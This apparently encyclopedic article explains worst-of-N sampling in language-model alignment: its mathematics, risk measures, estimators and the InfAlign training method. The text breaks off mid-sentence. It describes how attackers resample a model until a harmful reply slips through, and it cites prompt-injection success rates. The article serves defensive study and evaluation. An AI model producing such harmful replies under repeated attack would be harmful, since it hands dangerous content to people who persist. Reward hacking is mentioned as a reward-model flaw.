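# Worst-of-N sampling in language model alignment

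## What worst-of-N sampling is and who does the selecting

Worst-of-N sampling is a way of studying a language model by generating N responses to the same prompt, scoring each one, and keeping the response with the lowest score. It is used in alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and it mirrors the more common best-of-N sampling, which keeps the response with the highest score. In the research that gave worst-of-N its present meaning, the lowest-scoring response represents what a hostile person could extract from the model. Developers judge or train the model with that response in mind, and it is not meant for the user.

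### Policies, rewards and win rates

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and samples one, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Researchers call a model viewed this way a policy and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The base policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the model before the alignment step under discussion.

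A reward model is a second model that assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, where higher is better. It usually learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt. Annotators mark the response they prefer, and training pushes its score above the other's. The gap between the two scores usually determines the predicted chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. A gap of zero corresponds to 50% and a gap of two to about 88%.

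Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses the reward model to change the policy. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over the new policy's responses, and it is zero when the two policies are identical. If the new policy drops the lower-scoring half of the base policy's output and doubles the probability of everything else, the divergence is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence. Without such a penalty, training can degrade abilities that the reward model does not measure.

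Developers commonly report the result as a win rate, which is how often a response from one model scores higher than a response from another, with ties counting half. The policy that dropped its lower half would win against the base policy 75% of the time. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) gives a reason to count wins instead of averaging scores. Preference data determine the order of responses but not the distances between them, so any change to the scores that keeps the order fits the data equally well.

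The calibrated reward of a single response is the share of the base policy's responses to the same prompt that it outscores, a number from 0 to 1. Unlike raw scores, calibrated rewards are comparable across prompts. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between a response's score and its rank differed from prompt to prompt, so a raw score that is excellent for one prompt can be mediocre for another.

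Best-of-N needs no further training. The system draws N responses, scores them with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. Gui and colleagues give its win rate against the base policy as $N/(N+1)$ in the idealised case where no two responses tie, so the best of four wins 80% of the time. They also show that no policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy beats this win rate by as much as one percentage point. Best-of-N takes N times the computation of drawing a single response. The reward model also makes mistakes, and choosing the highest score tends to favour responses it has overrated. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe how increasing N can make responses worse for this reason, a problem known as reward hacking.

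### The lowest of N

Worst-of-N changes one word of the procedure. Draw $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from the policy and keep

$$y_{\text{WoN}} = \arg\min_{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x,y),$$

the response with the minimum reward.

Suppose someone asks a model whether it is all right to take extra paracetamol for a bad hangover. We sample five replies and score each one with a reward model trained on safety. The replies and scores here are invented.

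| Reply | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Warns against exceeding the packet dose, explains the risk to the liver, lists signs that call for a doctor | 0.91 |
| Says to stay within the packet dose and mentions alcohol briefly | 0.84 |
| Says to ask a pharmacist, and nothing else | 0.78 |
| States the usual daily limit and leaves out the alcohol | 0.55 |
| Says that a few extra tablets will do no harm | 0.12 |

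An ordinary user receives one reply. If the model is equally likely to give each of these five, the average score is 0.64 and the user has a four in five chance of avoiding the dangerous one. Best-of-5 sampling returns the full warning, while worst-of-5 returns the advice to take more tablets. If the dangerous reply makes up a fifth of the model's output, about 67% of new sets of five will contain it at least once.

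A second model's five replies to the same question score 0.70, 0.68, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.61. None is very good. A random reply from this model beats a random reply from the first only 40% of the time, so the second model looks weaker on the standard win rate. But its lowest score is 0.61, against 0.12 for the first model, so it wins when the worst replies are compared. The worst-of-N win rate repeats this comparison over many draws and prompts, using the lowest-scoring of each model's N responses. A developer who cares about the worst replies can therefore prefer a model that the standard win rate ranks second.

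### Where the name comes from

The term got its current sense from *InfAlign*, a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. *InfAlign* covers how to train a model when another procedure will be applied to its responses before anyone uses them. One such procedure is repeated sampling by an attacker looking for the most harmful reply. Earlier work on attacks called this best-of-N jailbreaking, where a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its training should have prevented. That name fits the attacker's view, since the most harmful reply is the one the attacker wants. Balashankar and colleagues took the defender's view and called it worst-of-N, since "the defender may assume that the attacker is choosing the worst outcome".

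A defender does not know what standard an attacker will use to select a response, so worst-of-N sampling assumes that a reward model does the selecting. It also fixes the prompt and makes the N draws independent, while a real attacker can reword the request after each refusal. These simplifications make it possible to derive a training target, but a good worst-of-N result does not by itself show that the model withstands attackers who adapt.

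The term "worst-of-n" was used before *InfAlign* without referring to an attacker. Gui and colleagues (2024) drew n responses, trained the model on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones, and called the lowest-scoring ones worst-of-n samples. *West-of-N* (2024) also selected the best and worst candidates from a pool, but used them to produce training data for reward models. Both papers use the lowest-scoring response to teach a preference, whereas in *InfAlign* it is the outcome the defender wants to avoid.

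### Who does the selecting

The formula does not specify who takes the minimum, and a good deal depends on it.

An attacker can deliberately select the worst of N samples by asking for a harmful answer repeatedly, discarding every refusal and keeping the one reply that complies. Nine failures matter little if the tenth attempt works. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reports that prompt injection, an attack that slips instructions into a model's input, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten tries, according to developers' own figures for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. A model's typical reply to a dangerous request is therefore a poor guide to what a determined person will eventually get.

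Evaluators select the lowest score only to report it. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) had each model answer the same clinical cases ten times and used a measure called Worst at k. This measure draws k of the ten scores for each case, takes the lowest, and averages those minima over the cases. It shows how much worse a model's answers can get when the question stays the same, which an evaluation with one answer per case cannot show.

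Sometimes nobody does the selecting, because a model that answers enough questions will eventually give some user a rare bad reply. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) contrasts the hundreds or thousands of queries in a typical evaluation with the billions that deployed models process daily. If a failure occurs once in a million responses, a test with 1,000 responses has about a 0.1% chance of showing it. The chance of at least one failure is 63% over a million responses and close to 100% over ten million. The draws here come from many prompts and many users, so this case stretches the definition, but the concern is still the worst response among N, where N is the whole volume of use.

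A deployer, the company or person who runs the system, can by contrast draw several candidates and decide which one the user sees. The published methods for doing this are designed to select a good candidate. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a rule that selects the highest-reward candidate among those that pass a learned safety check, and that can abstain when none passes. It analyses the danger that the selected reply passes the check but is still unsafe. Such a selection is a failed attempt to pick the best candidate, not an attempt to pick the one with the lowest reward.

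In published work on worst-of-N, other than work on building training data, the worst reply is picked by an attacker or an evaluator, or comes up by chance. A limited literature search found no proposal to show users the lowest-reward reply, and *InfAlign* does not recommend it. Whether a deployer could ever have good reason to do so is a separate question about decision rules.

### When the lowest number is the safest reply

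Much of the confusion about worst-of-N comes from whether a higher score means a better or worse response. A reward rises as a response gets better, so taking the minimum selects the worst response. Many safety systems instead produce a harm or cost score, which rises as a response gets worse, and taking the minimum of those scores selects the best response.

| What the number measures | The minimum is | The maximum is |
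|---|---|---|
| Safety | The least safe reply (worst-of-N) | The safest reply (best-of-N) |
| Harm | The safest reply (best-of-N for safety) | The most harmful reply (worst-of-N) |

In the paracetamol example, a harm score equal to one minus the safety score would range from 0.09 for the full warning to 0.88 for the advice to take more tablets. A system that returns the reply with the lowest harm score would return the full warning, so it performs best-of-5 sampling even though its code takes a minimum.

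Both conventions are common in the literature. Jones and colleagues define "worst-query risk" as a maximum, because their number is the probability that a query produces an undesired behaviour. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) selects among N candidates with a score that combines reward with a penalty for cost, so a low cost counts in a candidate's favour. An engineer who applies the rule "a cautious system takes the lowest score" to a reward model trained on safety will build a system that selects the most dangerous candidate.

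The word "conservative" can cause the same mistake, partly because it has another technical use. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara and Uchibe, 2025) analyses versions of best-of-N that don't fully trust the reward model, and shows that this caution amounts to maximising the worst case over a set of possible errors in the reward. In a simplified example, the reply scored 0.91 might deserve as little as 0.61, while the reply scored 0.84 deserves at least 0.79. A cautious chooser takes the second because its guaranteed value is higher. The minimum here is taken over the errors the scorer might have made about each reply, and the choice among replies is still a maximum. Doubt about the top score is a reason to discount it, but doesn't justify choosing the lowest-scored reply.

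"Worst" means worst by the standard that the reward model learned. A reward model trained on helpfulness might well give the lowest score of the five replies to the one that only advises asking a pharmacist, and worst-of-5 would then return a harmless but rather useless answer. Balashankar and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used worst-of-N only for harmlessness, and best-of-N for helpfulness and for summaries of Reddit posts. This division makes sense because an attacker gains nothing by collecting unhelpful answers.

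### The harms in view

One harm is an unsafe answer that someone gets by trying repeatedly. A model may refuse a dangerous request nearly every time and still comply often enough to be useful to a patient attacker. Here N is the number of attempts the attacker can make, which the defender has to guess.

A model used at scale can produce rare failures without anyone trying to cause them. N is then the number of responses the model gives while deployed, and the average response is a poor guide to the risk. Jones and colleagues are most concerned with behaviour so serious that a single instance could be catastrophic, such as giving usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical. The same failure rate would hardly matter for clumsy summaries or dull jokes.

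Unreliability is itself a harm wherever a single error can do serious harm, and medicine is the standard example. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) highlights HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations developed with 262 physicians. Leading models had doubled their average scores on it within a year, but their worst-case performance was a third lower, and they remained unreliable in emergencies and in asking for missing information. These results are for models from mid-2025 or earlier. Unlike an attacker, a patient will often ask once and act on the reply, so the worst of ten answers overstates the harm any one patient should expect. It is useful to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model, because the hospital needs to know how much answers to the same question can vary.

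## The mathematics of the lowest of N scores

The mathematics of worst-of-N becomes simpler once calibrated rewards, which record only a response's rank within the base policy's output, replace raw scores. To allow for ties, Balashankar and colleagues define the calibrated reward of a response $y$ through a comparison with a fresh response $z$ from the base policy to the same prompt:

$$C(x,y) = \Pr[r(x,z) < r(x,y)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[r(x,z) = r(x,y)].$$

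A response's calibrated reward does not change if the scores change but keep their order. The average calibrated reward of a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the base policy.

If no two responses tie, the calibrated reward of a random base response is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For any fraction $u$, a response has a calibrated reward of at most $u$ exactly when it is in the lowest-scoring fraction $u$ of the base policy's output, which happens with probability $u$. This holds for every prompt, base policy and reward model, so a result about N uniform random numbers applies to all of them.

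Because of this generality, a model whose every reply is dangerous has the same uniform distribution of calibrated rewards as a model whose every reply is harmless. Calibrated rewards measure how low a response ranks among its model's responses. Determining how bad the response is requires the raw scores or a judge.

### The distribution of the lowest rank

Draw N responses from the base policy. The lowest calibrated reward among them exceeds $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $(1-u)^N$. The lowest is therefore at most $u$ with probability $1-(1-u)^N$, and differentiating gives its density:

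$$f_N(u) = N(1-u)^{N-1}.$$

The density is also the factor by which selection changes a response's probability, so worst-of-N returns $y$ with probability $N(1-C(x,y))^{N-1}$ times its probability under the base policy. (The appendix proof in *InfAlign* omits the leading N, but the lemma in the main text includes it.) With N = 4, the worst responses become four times as likely, a median response half as likely, and the best almost impossible. Responses in roughly the bottom 37% gain probability and the rest lose it.

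The average rank of the selected response follows by integration:

$$\int_0^1 u\,N(1-u)^{N-1}\,du = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

A counting argument gives the same answer. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal et al., 2024) uses it for best-of-n, and it also works for worst-of-N with the order reversed. If worst-of-N selects from N base responses and one more base response serves as the opponent, worst-of-N wins only if the opponent is the lowest of all N + 1. Each response has the same chance of being lowest, so $1/(N+1)$ is also the win rate against a single base response. The worst-of-N win rate is a different quantity, because the opponent also submits its worst of N responses, so a model compared with itself scores 50%.

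For the KL divergence, take the average of the logarithm of the density under worst-of-N:

$$\int_0^1 f_N(u)\log f_N(u)\,du = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log(1-u)] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The last step holds because $\log(1-u)$ averages $-1/N$ under this density. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

| N | Average rank, equal to the win rate against one base response | KL divergence from the base policy |
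|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64 nats |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 3.62 nats |

The divergence grows slowly with N. Once N is large, drawing ten times as many samples adds about 2.3 nats and divides the average rank by about ten.

The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds the divergence in the other direction, from the base policy to the selected one, at $N - 1 - \log N$, which is 1.6 nats for N = 4 and 94 for N = 100. This reversed divergence averages over the base policy's output, so it gives great weight to the good responses that selection has almost eliminated. RLHF penalises the first version, which averages over the new policy's output.

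### Ties and short answers

Language models produce discrete text, so the same reply can turn up twice, and a scorer can give different replies the same score. Beirami and colleagues showed that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n, though earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their results also apply to worst-of-N once the sign of the reward is reversed.

Their simplest example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with reward 0 and one with reward 1. The calibrated rewards are 0.25 and 0.75, because each output ties with itself half the time. Worst-of-4 returns the reward-0 output 15 times out of 16. Its average calibrated reward is 0.28 and its divergence is 0.46 nats, whereas the formulas give 0.20 and 0.64. At N = 100 the formulas give about 0.01 and 3.62 nats, but the true values have leveled off at 0.25 and 0.69, because a few draws almost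 always include the reward-0 output and the model has no worse one.

The error is usually negligible for long responses. If no single response has a probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues bound the error in the divergence by $2n(n-1)\delta$ and the error in the win rate by $(n-1)\delta/2$. With 100 draws and no response more likely than one in a million, those bounds are about 0.02 nats and 0.00005. The error can be larger for short factual answers. When Beirami and colleagues asked Google's Gemma 9B for the capital of France, the standard formula was already loose at about 20 draws.

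These bounds assume that different responses get different scores. A pass/fail scorer violates this assumption, however varied the text is. If the selector breaks ties at random, selection changes only the proportion of failures, and the divergence cannot exceed $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the base policy's failure rate. The quantity of interest for such a scorer is the probability that the selected response fails.

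### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose that each response to a prompt fails independently with probability $p$. All N responses pass with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each response independently fails with probability $p = 0.1\%$, a set of 100 contains at least one failure about 9.5% of the time, and a set of 1,000 about 63% of the time. The probability is about 63% whenever $p$ is small and $N = 1/p$, because the probability of no failures, $(1-1/N)^N$, approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, as $N$ grows.

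For small $p$, the chance of at least one failure depends almost entirely on the product $Np$. If a developer cuts the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, the risk over 1,000 attempts falls from 63% to 9.5%, but it returns to 63% if an attacker can make 10,000 attempts. Cutting the failure rate tenfold therefore means that an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, which helps a lot if attempts are expensive or the provider limits them. The formula holds only for a single fixed $p$, so failure rates that vary between prompts need a different calculation.

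The same expression appeared above as the probability that the lowest rank is at most $u$. The two match because a failure can be defined as any response scoring at or below a chosen threshold. The failure formula then gives the probability that the lowest of N scores is at or below that threshold, and applying it at every threshold gives the full distribution of the minimum.

### Averaging the bottom of the distribution

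Let $q(u)$ be the raw score at rank $u$, so that $q(0.5)$ is the median score and $q(0.1)$ the score that 10% of responses fall below. The expected score of the worst of N is

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(r_1,\dots,r_N)] = \int_0^1 q(u)\,N(1-u)^{N-1}\,du.$$

The expected lowest of N scores is a weighted average of all the score quantiles, with the most weight on the lowest. For N = 4, the worst tenth of responses carries 34% of the weight and the worst half carries 94%.

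Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the more familiar way to summarise bad outcomes. It averages a fixed worst fraction $\alpha$ and ignores everything else:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha q(u)\,du.$$

The expected minimum and CVaR correspond to attackers who behave differently. One makes N attempts and keeps the worst reply, whose average score is the expected minimum. The other keeps asking until a reply falls within the worst fraction $\alpha$, and the average score of the replies obtained this way is CVaR. Beirami and colleagues analysed the benign version of the second procedure, which they call rewind-and-repeat. Applied to the worst replies instead of the best, their formulas give an average rank of $\alpha/2$ and a divergence of $\log(1/\alpha)$. To match worst-of-4's average rank of 0.2, the second attacker must accept any reply in the worst 40%. This takes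 2.5 attempts on average instead of four, so an attacker who can recognise a usable reply and stop there is more efficient by that measure, though the divergence is higher, at 0.92 nats.

In general, the lowest of N scores has the same average rank as the worst $2/(N+1)$ of responses, so worst-of-19 corresponds to CVaR at 10%. The two still weight responses differently. CVaR gives every response in the bottom tenth a weight of 10 and all others zero. Worst-of-19 places 86% of its total weight on the bottom tenth and the other 14% above it, but its weight rises to 19 at the very bottom. A disastrous reply that occurs once in 10,000 responses therefore lowers the expected minimum of 19 nearly twice as much as it lowers CVaR.

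*On coherency and other properties of MAXVAR* (Sun and Yao, 2017) proves that the expected minimum of N scores is exactly an average of CVaRs over all worst fractions $\alpha$, with weights $N(N-1)\alpha(1-\alpha)^{N-2}$. The paper states the result for the maximum of n losses, which is the same problem with the sign reversed. For N = 4, the average fraction is 40%, in line with the matching rule. CVaR requires choosing a single fraction, whereas worst-of-N in effect averages over all of them.

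Whether the expected minimum or CVaR is the better measure depends on the purpose. In *Coherent Measurement of Factor Risks*, Cherny and Madan prefer the expected minimum for financial portfolios because CVaR is the same for two distributions with the same tail, even when one is clearly better everywhere else. For a safety evaluation, the expected minimum's sensitivity to the rest of the distribution can be a drawback. If a developer improves middling replies and leaves the worst tenth unchanged, the expected minimum of four rises but CVaR at 10% does not. If only the worst tenth can hurt anyone, CVaR is the more accurate measure. A larger N makes the expected minimum less sensitive to middling replies but doesn't remove their effect.

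### MINVAR and coherent risk

Finance used the expected minimum well before alignment research did. In *Coherent Measurement of Factor Risks*, Cherny and Madan define a risk measure, Alpha V@R, as minus the expected minimum of several independent copies of a portfolio's profit, so a larger value means more risk. The measure later became known as MINVAR, a name that Sun and Yao trace to Cherny and Madan's 2009 paper, *New Measures for Performance Evaluation*. That paper rates a cash flow by how much stress it can take before its expected value stops being positive. With MINVAR, the stress level is the number of draws. For example, if an investment gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise, its expected minimum is 1.9 over three draws and −0.3 over four, so it tolerates at most three draws.

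MINVAR is a coherent risk measure, which means it obeys four rules. If one position pays at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk is no higher. Doubling a position doubles its risk, and adding a guaranteed gain of 5 lowers the risk by 5. The most important rule in practice is subadditivity, which means the risk of two positions together never exceeds the sum of their separate risks. Limiting the risk of each part of a portfolio therefore also limits the risk of the whole.

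Value at risk, an older standard in banking, lacks this guarantee. It is the loss at a single quantile, regardless of how much worse losses get beyond it. Cherny and Madan repeat an example with 25 traders. Each gains 1 with probability 24/25 and loses 100 otherwise, and exactly one of them loses on any given day, so together they lose 76 every day. Value at risk at the 5% level rates every trader as safe, because each has only a 4% chance of loss. The expected minimum of four draws is about −14 for each trader, so MINVAR rates all 25 as risky.

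MINVAR is subadditive because the lowest of several sums cannot be less than the sum of the separate minima, since the two parts of each sum may not reach their worst values together. If a language model's score is the sum of a safety score and an accuracy score, the expected worst total is therefore at least the expected worst safety score plus the expected worst accuracy score, which can be measured separately.

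Coherence assumes that the size of a score is meaningful, as it is for money. A reward model trained on preferences is reliable mainly for ranking, so adding two of its scores, or doubling one, may have no clear meaning. The guarantee is more useful when the score counts something tangible, such as clinical errors in an answer. Coherence also does not determine how a measure behaves over time. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures and dynamic performance measures* (Bielecki, Cialenco and Liu, 2023) studies a broad class of coherent measures that includes MINVAR. Within that class, only the plain average satisfies the strong form of consistency, under which two positions that are sure to look equally risky tomorrow must look equally risky today. This would matter when scoring a long conversation stage by stage.

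### Estimating the worst of k from n samples

An evaluator who has drawn n responses often wants the expected lowest score among a smaller number k. Splitting the responses into groups of k and averaging the group minima gives a valid estimate, but the result depends on which responses are grouped together. Averaging the minimum over every possible subset of size k removes that dependence and uses the data better.

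There is no need to list the subsets. Sort the scores upwards as $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$. The i-th score is the minimum of a subset when the other k − 1 members all come from the n − i scores above it, which can happen in $\binom{n-i}{k-1}$ ways. The estimate is therefore

$$\widehat{W}_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, r_{(i)}.$$

For n = 4 and k = 2 there are six pairs. The lowest score is the minimum in three of them, the second lowest in two, the third in one and the highest in none, so the weights are 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. With scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the estimate is 0.40. Splitting the same four scores into two pairs and averaging their minimums gives 0.50 or 0.35, depending on the split.

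If the draws are independent, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions with fresh responses it averages to the true expected minimum of k. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, use the same subset average for best-of-N, with the order of the weights reversed. They can then use one pool of responses for every N they want to compare, which saves a good deal of sampling.

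Their method also separates the score that selects a response from the reward that evaluates it. In worst-of-N, a reward model can likewise rank the responses, which determines the weights, while a judge supplies the values to average. The result estimates the harm score the judge would give to the response that the reward model ranks lowest. If the reward model is a poor guide to harm, this estimate can be low even though the pool contains a much more harmful response.

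For pass/fail scores with f failures among n responses, the estimated chance of at least one failure in k draws becomes

$$1-\binom{n-f}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If one of 100 sampled responses fails, a random subset of k = 10 has exactly a 10% chance of including the failure. Substituting the observed 1% failure rate into $1-(1-p)^{10}$ gives 9.6%, and this shortcut underestimates the true probability on average.

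The subset method works only up to k = n, since no subset is larger than the pool, and its estimates become noisy well before that. The lowest score has a weight of k/n, so with 100 responses and k = 50, a single response carries half the weight. If the pool contains no failures, the estimate is zero for every k, whether the true failure rate is zero or one in a thousand.

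## The best training target when the worst of N responses counts

Ordinary RLHF maximises the reward of a single response, which is the wrong target if an attacker will draw N responses and keep the worst. Suppose two trained models each beat the base policy 75% of the time when both sides give one response. The first never gives a response from the lower-scoring half of the base policy's output. The second gives responses from the base policy's worst tenth as often as the base policy does, and otherwise gives only responses from about the top third. If each side instead draws four responses and only its worst is compared, the first model beats the base policy 97% of the time and the second only 71%.

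### The objective and its penalty

Balashankar and colleagues therefore put the selection into the training objective. For each prompt $x$, they look for the policy that maximises

$$W^{\text{WoN}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}} \mid x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the worst-of-N win rate against the base policy. The second is the same KL penalty as in RLHF. With N = 1, the objective is the ordinary win rate minus the penalty.

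The penalty compares the two models' full distributions over responses, even though the win rate depends only on the worst of N. Comparing their worst-of-N distributions would make the problem easier, because one could train the worst-of-N distribution as in an ordinary alignment problem. Balashankar and colleagues decided against this because only the attacker uses the model that way, and the model has to remain good at the tasks other people use it for, such as step-by-step reasoning. With N = 4, the better half of the base policy's responses makes up only 6% of the worst-of-N distribution, so a penalty on that distribution would do little to protect good responses.

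Their appendix also proves that, for log-linear models, the ordinary KL penalty has the same effect as training on the reward while continuing to train on the examples that produced the base policy. In these simplified models, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising term.

### From the objective to a reward

For any reward $R$, the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty has a known form:

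$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The sign $\propto$ means that the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If one response's reward exceeds another's by $\beta$, training multiplies the ratio of the first response's probability to the second's by $e$, or about 2.7.

The same formula can also be used to get a reward from a policy. Suppose $\pi^*$ is the policy that solves the worst-of-N problem, and set $R(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$. Ordinary RLHF with this reward produces $\pi^*$. Balashankar and colleagues prove this for any selection procedure, not just worst-of-N (Lemma 1). A developer can therefore keep the existing training algorithm and change only the reward. However, the proof doesn't show how to find that reward without already knowing $\pi^*$.

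Their Theorem 1 says more about the reward. If the selection procedure is smooth enough to differentiate, the optimal policy satisfies the formula above with

$$R(x,y) = \left.\frac{\partial W^{\text{WoN}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}} \mid x)}{\partial \pi(y \mid x)}\right|_{\pi=\pi^*}.$$

The reward for a response is the rate at which the worst-of-N win rate changes as the response becomes more likely. This reward depends on the model's other responses. A mediocre reply lowers the win rate substantially when the model's other replies are excellent, since it will often be the worst of the N, but it has little effect when the model already produces many worse replies. Because the reward and the policy depend on each other, the paper calls their equations coupled. Without selection, the reward no longer depends on the policy, and the right reward is the calibrated reward.

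Balashankar and colleagues give two reasons why solving the coupled equations by alternating between them fails for real models. This method computes the reward for the current policy, trains a new policy on it, and repeats. The first reason is that the exact reward takes too much computation, because it involves a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens.

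Second, the alternation may not lead to the best policy. In *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) prove that a related training method converges when the objective is concave, meaning that each further step in the same direction brings no more benefit than the one before. They list worst-of-N as a non-concave objective.

The alternation can settle on a policy much worse than the best one. Suppose the base policy passes a safety check half the time, and the objective is the probability that all ten sampled responses pass, minus the KL penalty with $\beta = 1$. If the current policy passes with probability $s$, the reward for passing is $10s^9$. This is only about 0.02 at the start, so training barely changes the policy, and the alternation settles at a pass rate of 50.5%. The best policy passes more than 99.9% of the time and has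 a far higher objective, but reaching it requires going through intermediate pass rates where improvement brings almost no benefit.

This trap doesn't arise in the opposite problem, where one success among k attempts is enough. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) show in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that the problem's equation for the optimal pass rate has exactly one solution. The reward for success there is $k(1-s)^{k-1}$, which shrinks as the model improves. In the ten-response example the reward grows instead, so it favours prompts on which the model is already nearly safe.

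### Calibrate, transform, train

Balashankar and colleagues avoid most of the computation with a three-step method called InfAlign-CTRL. The first step calibrates the reward by drawing K responses to each training prompt from the base policy and recording what share of them a new response beats. The second applies a fixed function $\Phi$ to this calibrated reward. The third runs ordinary RLHF with the result as the reward. Only $\Phi$, which assigns a reward to each rank between 0 and 1, is specific to worst-of-N.

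Theorem 2 makes it possible to find a good curve without training a large model for each candidate, which would be very expensive. The theorem applies to selection procedures that multiply a response's probability by a factor depending only on its rank among the model's own responses. Worst-of-N is one of these, with a factor proportional to $(1-u)^{N-1}$ at rank $u$. If no two responses tie, the trained policy's worst-of-N win rate and its KL divergence depend only on $\Phi$, $\beta$ and N, so they are the same for every base policy and reward model.

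A developer can therefore design $\Phi$ on a toy model whose responses are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, where each response's reward is the number itself. The best $\Phi$ for the toy model is also the best for a large language model, as long as calibration is exact and training reaches the optimum.

### The win-rate formula and the fixed point

In the toy model, training with $\Phi$ turns the uniform density into one proportional to $e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}$. Let $F(u)$ be the probability that the trained policy gives a response at or below rank $u$ of the base policy's output:

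$$F(u) = \frac{\int_0^u e^{\Phi(v)/\beta}\,dv}{\int_0^1 e^{\Phi(v)/\beta}\,dv}.$$

Theorem 3 gives the win rate as

$$W^{\text{WoN}} = N\int_0^1 (1-F(u))^N (1-u)^{N-1}\,du.$$

The base policy's worst response falls at rank $u$ with density $N(1-u)^{N-1}$, as derived earlier. The trained model wins if all N of its own responses rank above $u$, which has probability $(1-F(u))^N$. The integral averages this probability over all possible ranks of the base policy's worst response. If training changes nothing, $F(u) = u$ and the win probability is 50%.

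Differentiating this win rate, as Theorem 1 requires, leads to the pair of equations in Corollary 2:

$$\Phi(u) = -N^2\int_u^1 \bigl[(1-F(v))\,(1-v)\bigr]^{N-1}\,dv, \qquad f(u) \propto e^{\Phi(u)/\beta},$$

where $f$ is the density of $F$. The rewards are negative because the best possible response has reward zero. Raising a response past rank $v$ changes the outcome only if the base policy's worst response is at $v$ and the trained model's other N − 1 responses are all above it. The two factors in the integral measure how often each of these happens.

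The equations are still coupled but now involve curves on a line rather than every possible text, so a computer can alternate between them with little computation. Balashankar and colleagues do this until the curve stops changing, and call the resulting reward the fixed point. Corollary 2 gives a condition that the best curve must meet, but other curves might meet it too.

The alternation would be unnecessary if the base policy submitted only one response. Matrenok and colleagues find an explicit solution when the best of k responses competes against a single response from the base policy. The same integration works for the worst of N and gives $f(u) = A - (1-F(u))^N/\beta$, where the constant $A$ makes the total probability one. In Corollary 2, the base policy also submits its worst of N, which adds the factor $(1-v)^{N-1}$ and prevents this integration from giving an explicit solution.

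### The first iteration

The first round of the alternation needs no computer. Before training, the policy is the base policy, so $F(v) = v$ and the integral becomes

$$\Phi(u) = -N^2\int_u^1(1-v)^{2N-2}\,dv = -\frac{N^2(1-u)^{2N-1}}{2N-1}.$$

| Rank in the base policy's output | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (lowest) | −1.00 | −1.33 | −2.29 |
| 0.1 | −0.90 | −0.97 | −1.09 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.56 | −0.31 |
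| 0.5 (median) | −0.50 | −0.17 | −0.02 |
| 1 (highest) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With N = 1, the reward equals the calibrated reward minus one, so it rises evenly with rank. With N = 4, it rises by about 2.27 from the lowest rank to the median, but only by about 0.02 from the median to the top. The second gain is small because a response that ranks above the median is rarely the worst of four, so improving it further seldom changes the winner.

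The training signal for the worst responses is strong from the start, unlike in the pass/fail example. An untrained model wins half its comparisons against the base policy, so even a small improvement in its worst responses raises the win rate. The next round uses the new policy's $F$. Because bad responses are now rarer, a middling response is more often the worst of the four, and the reward puts more weight on the middle ranks than before.

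### Exponential rewards and the simulated comparison

For practical training, Balashankar and colleagues replace the fixed point with a simpler curve:

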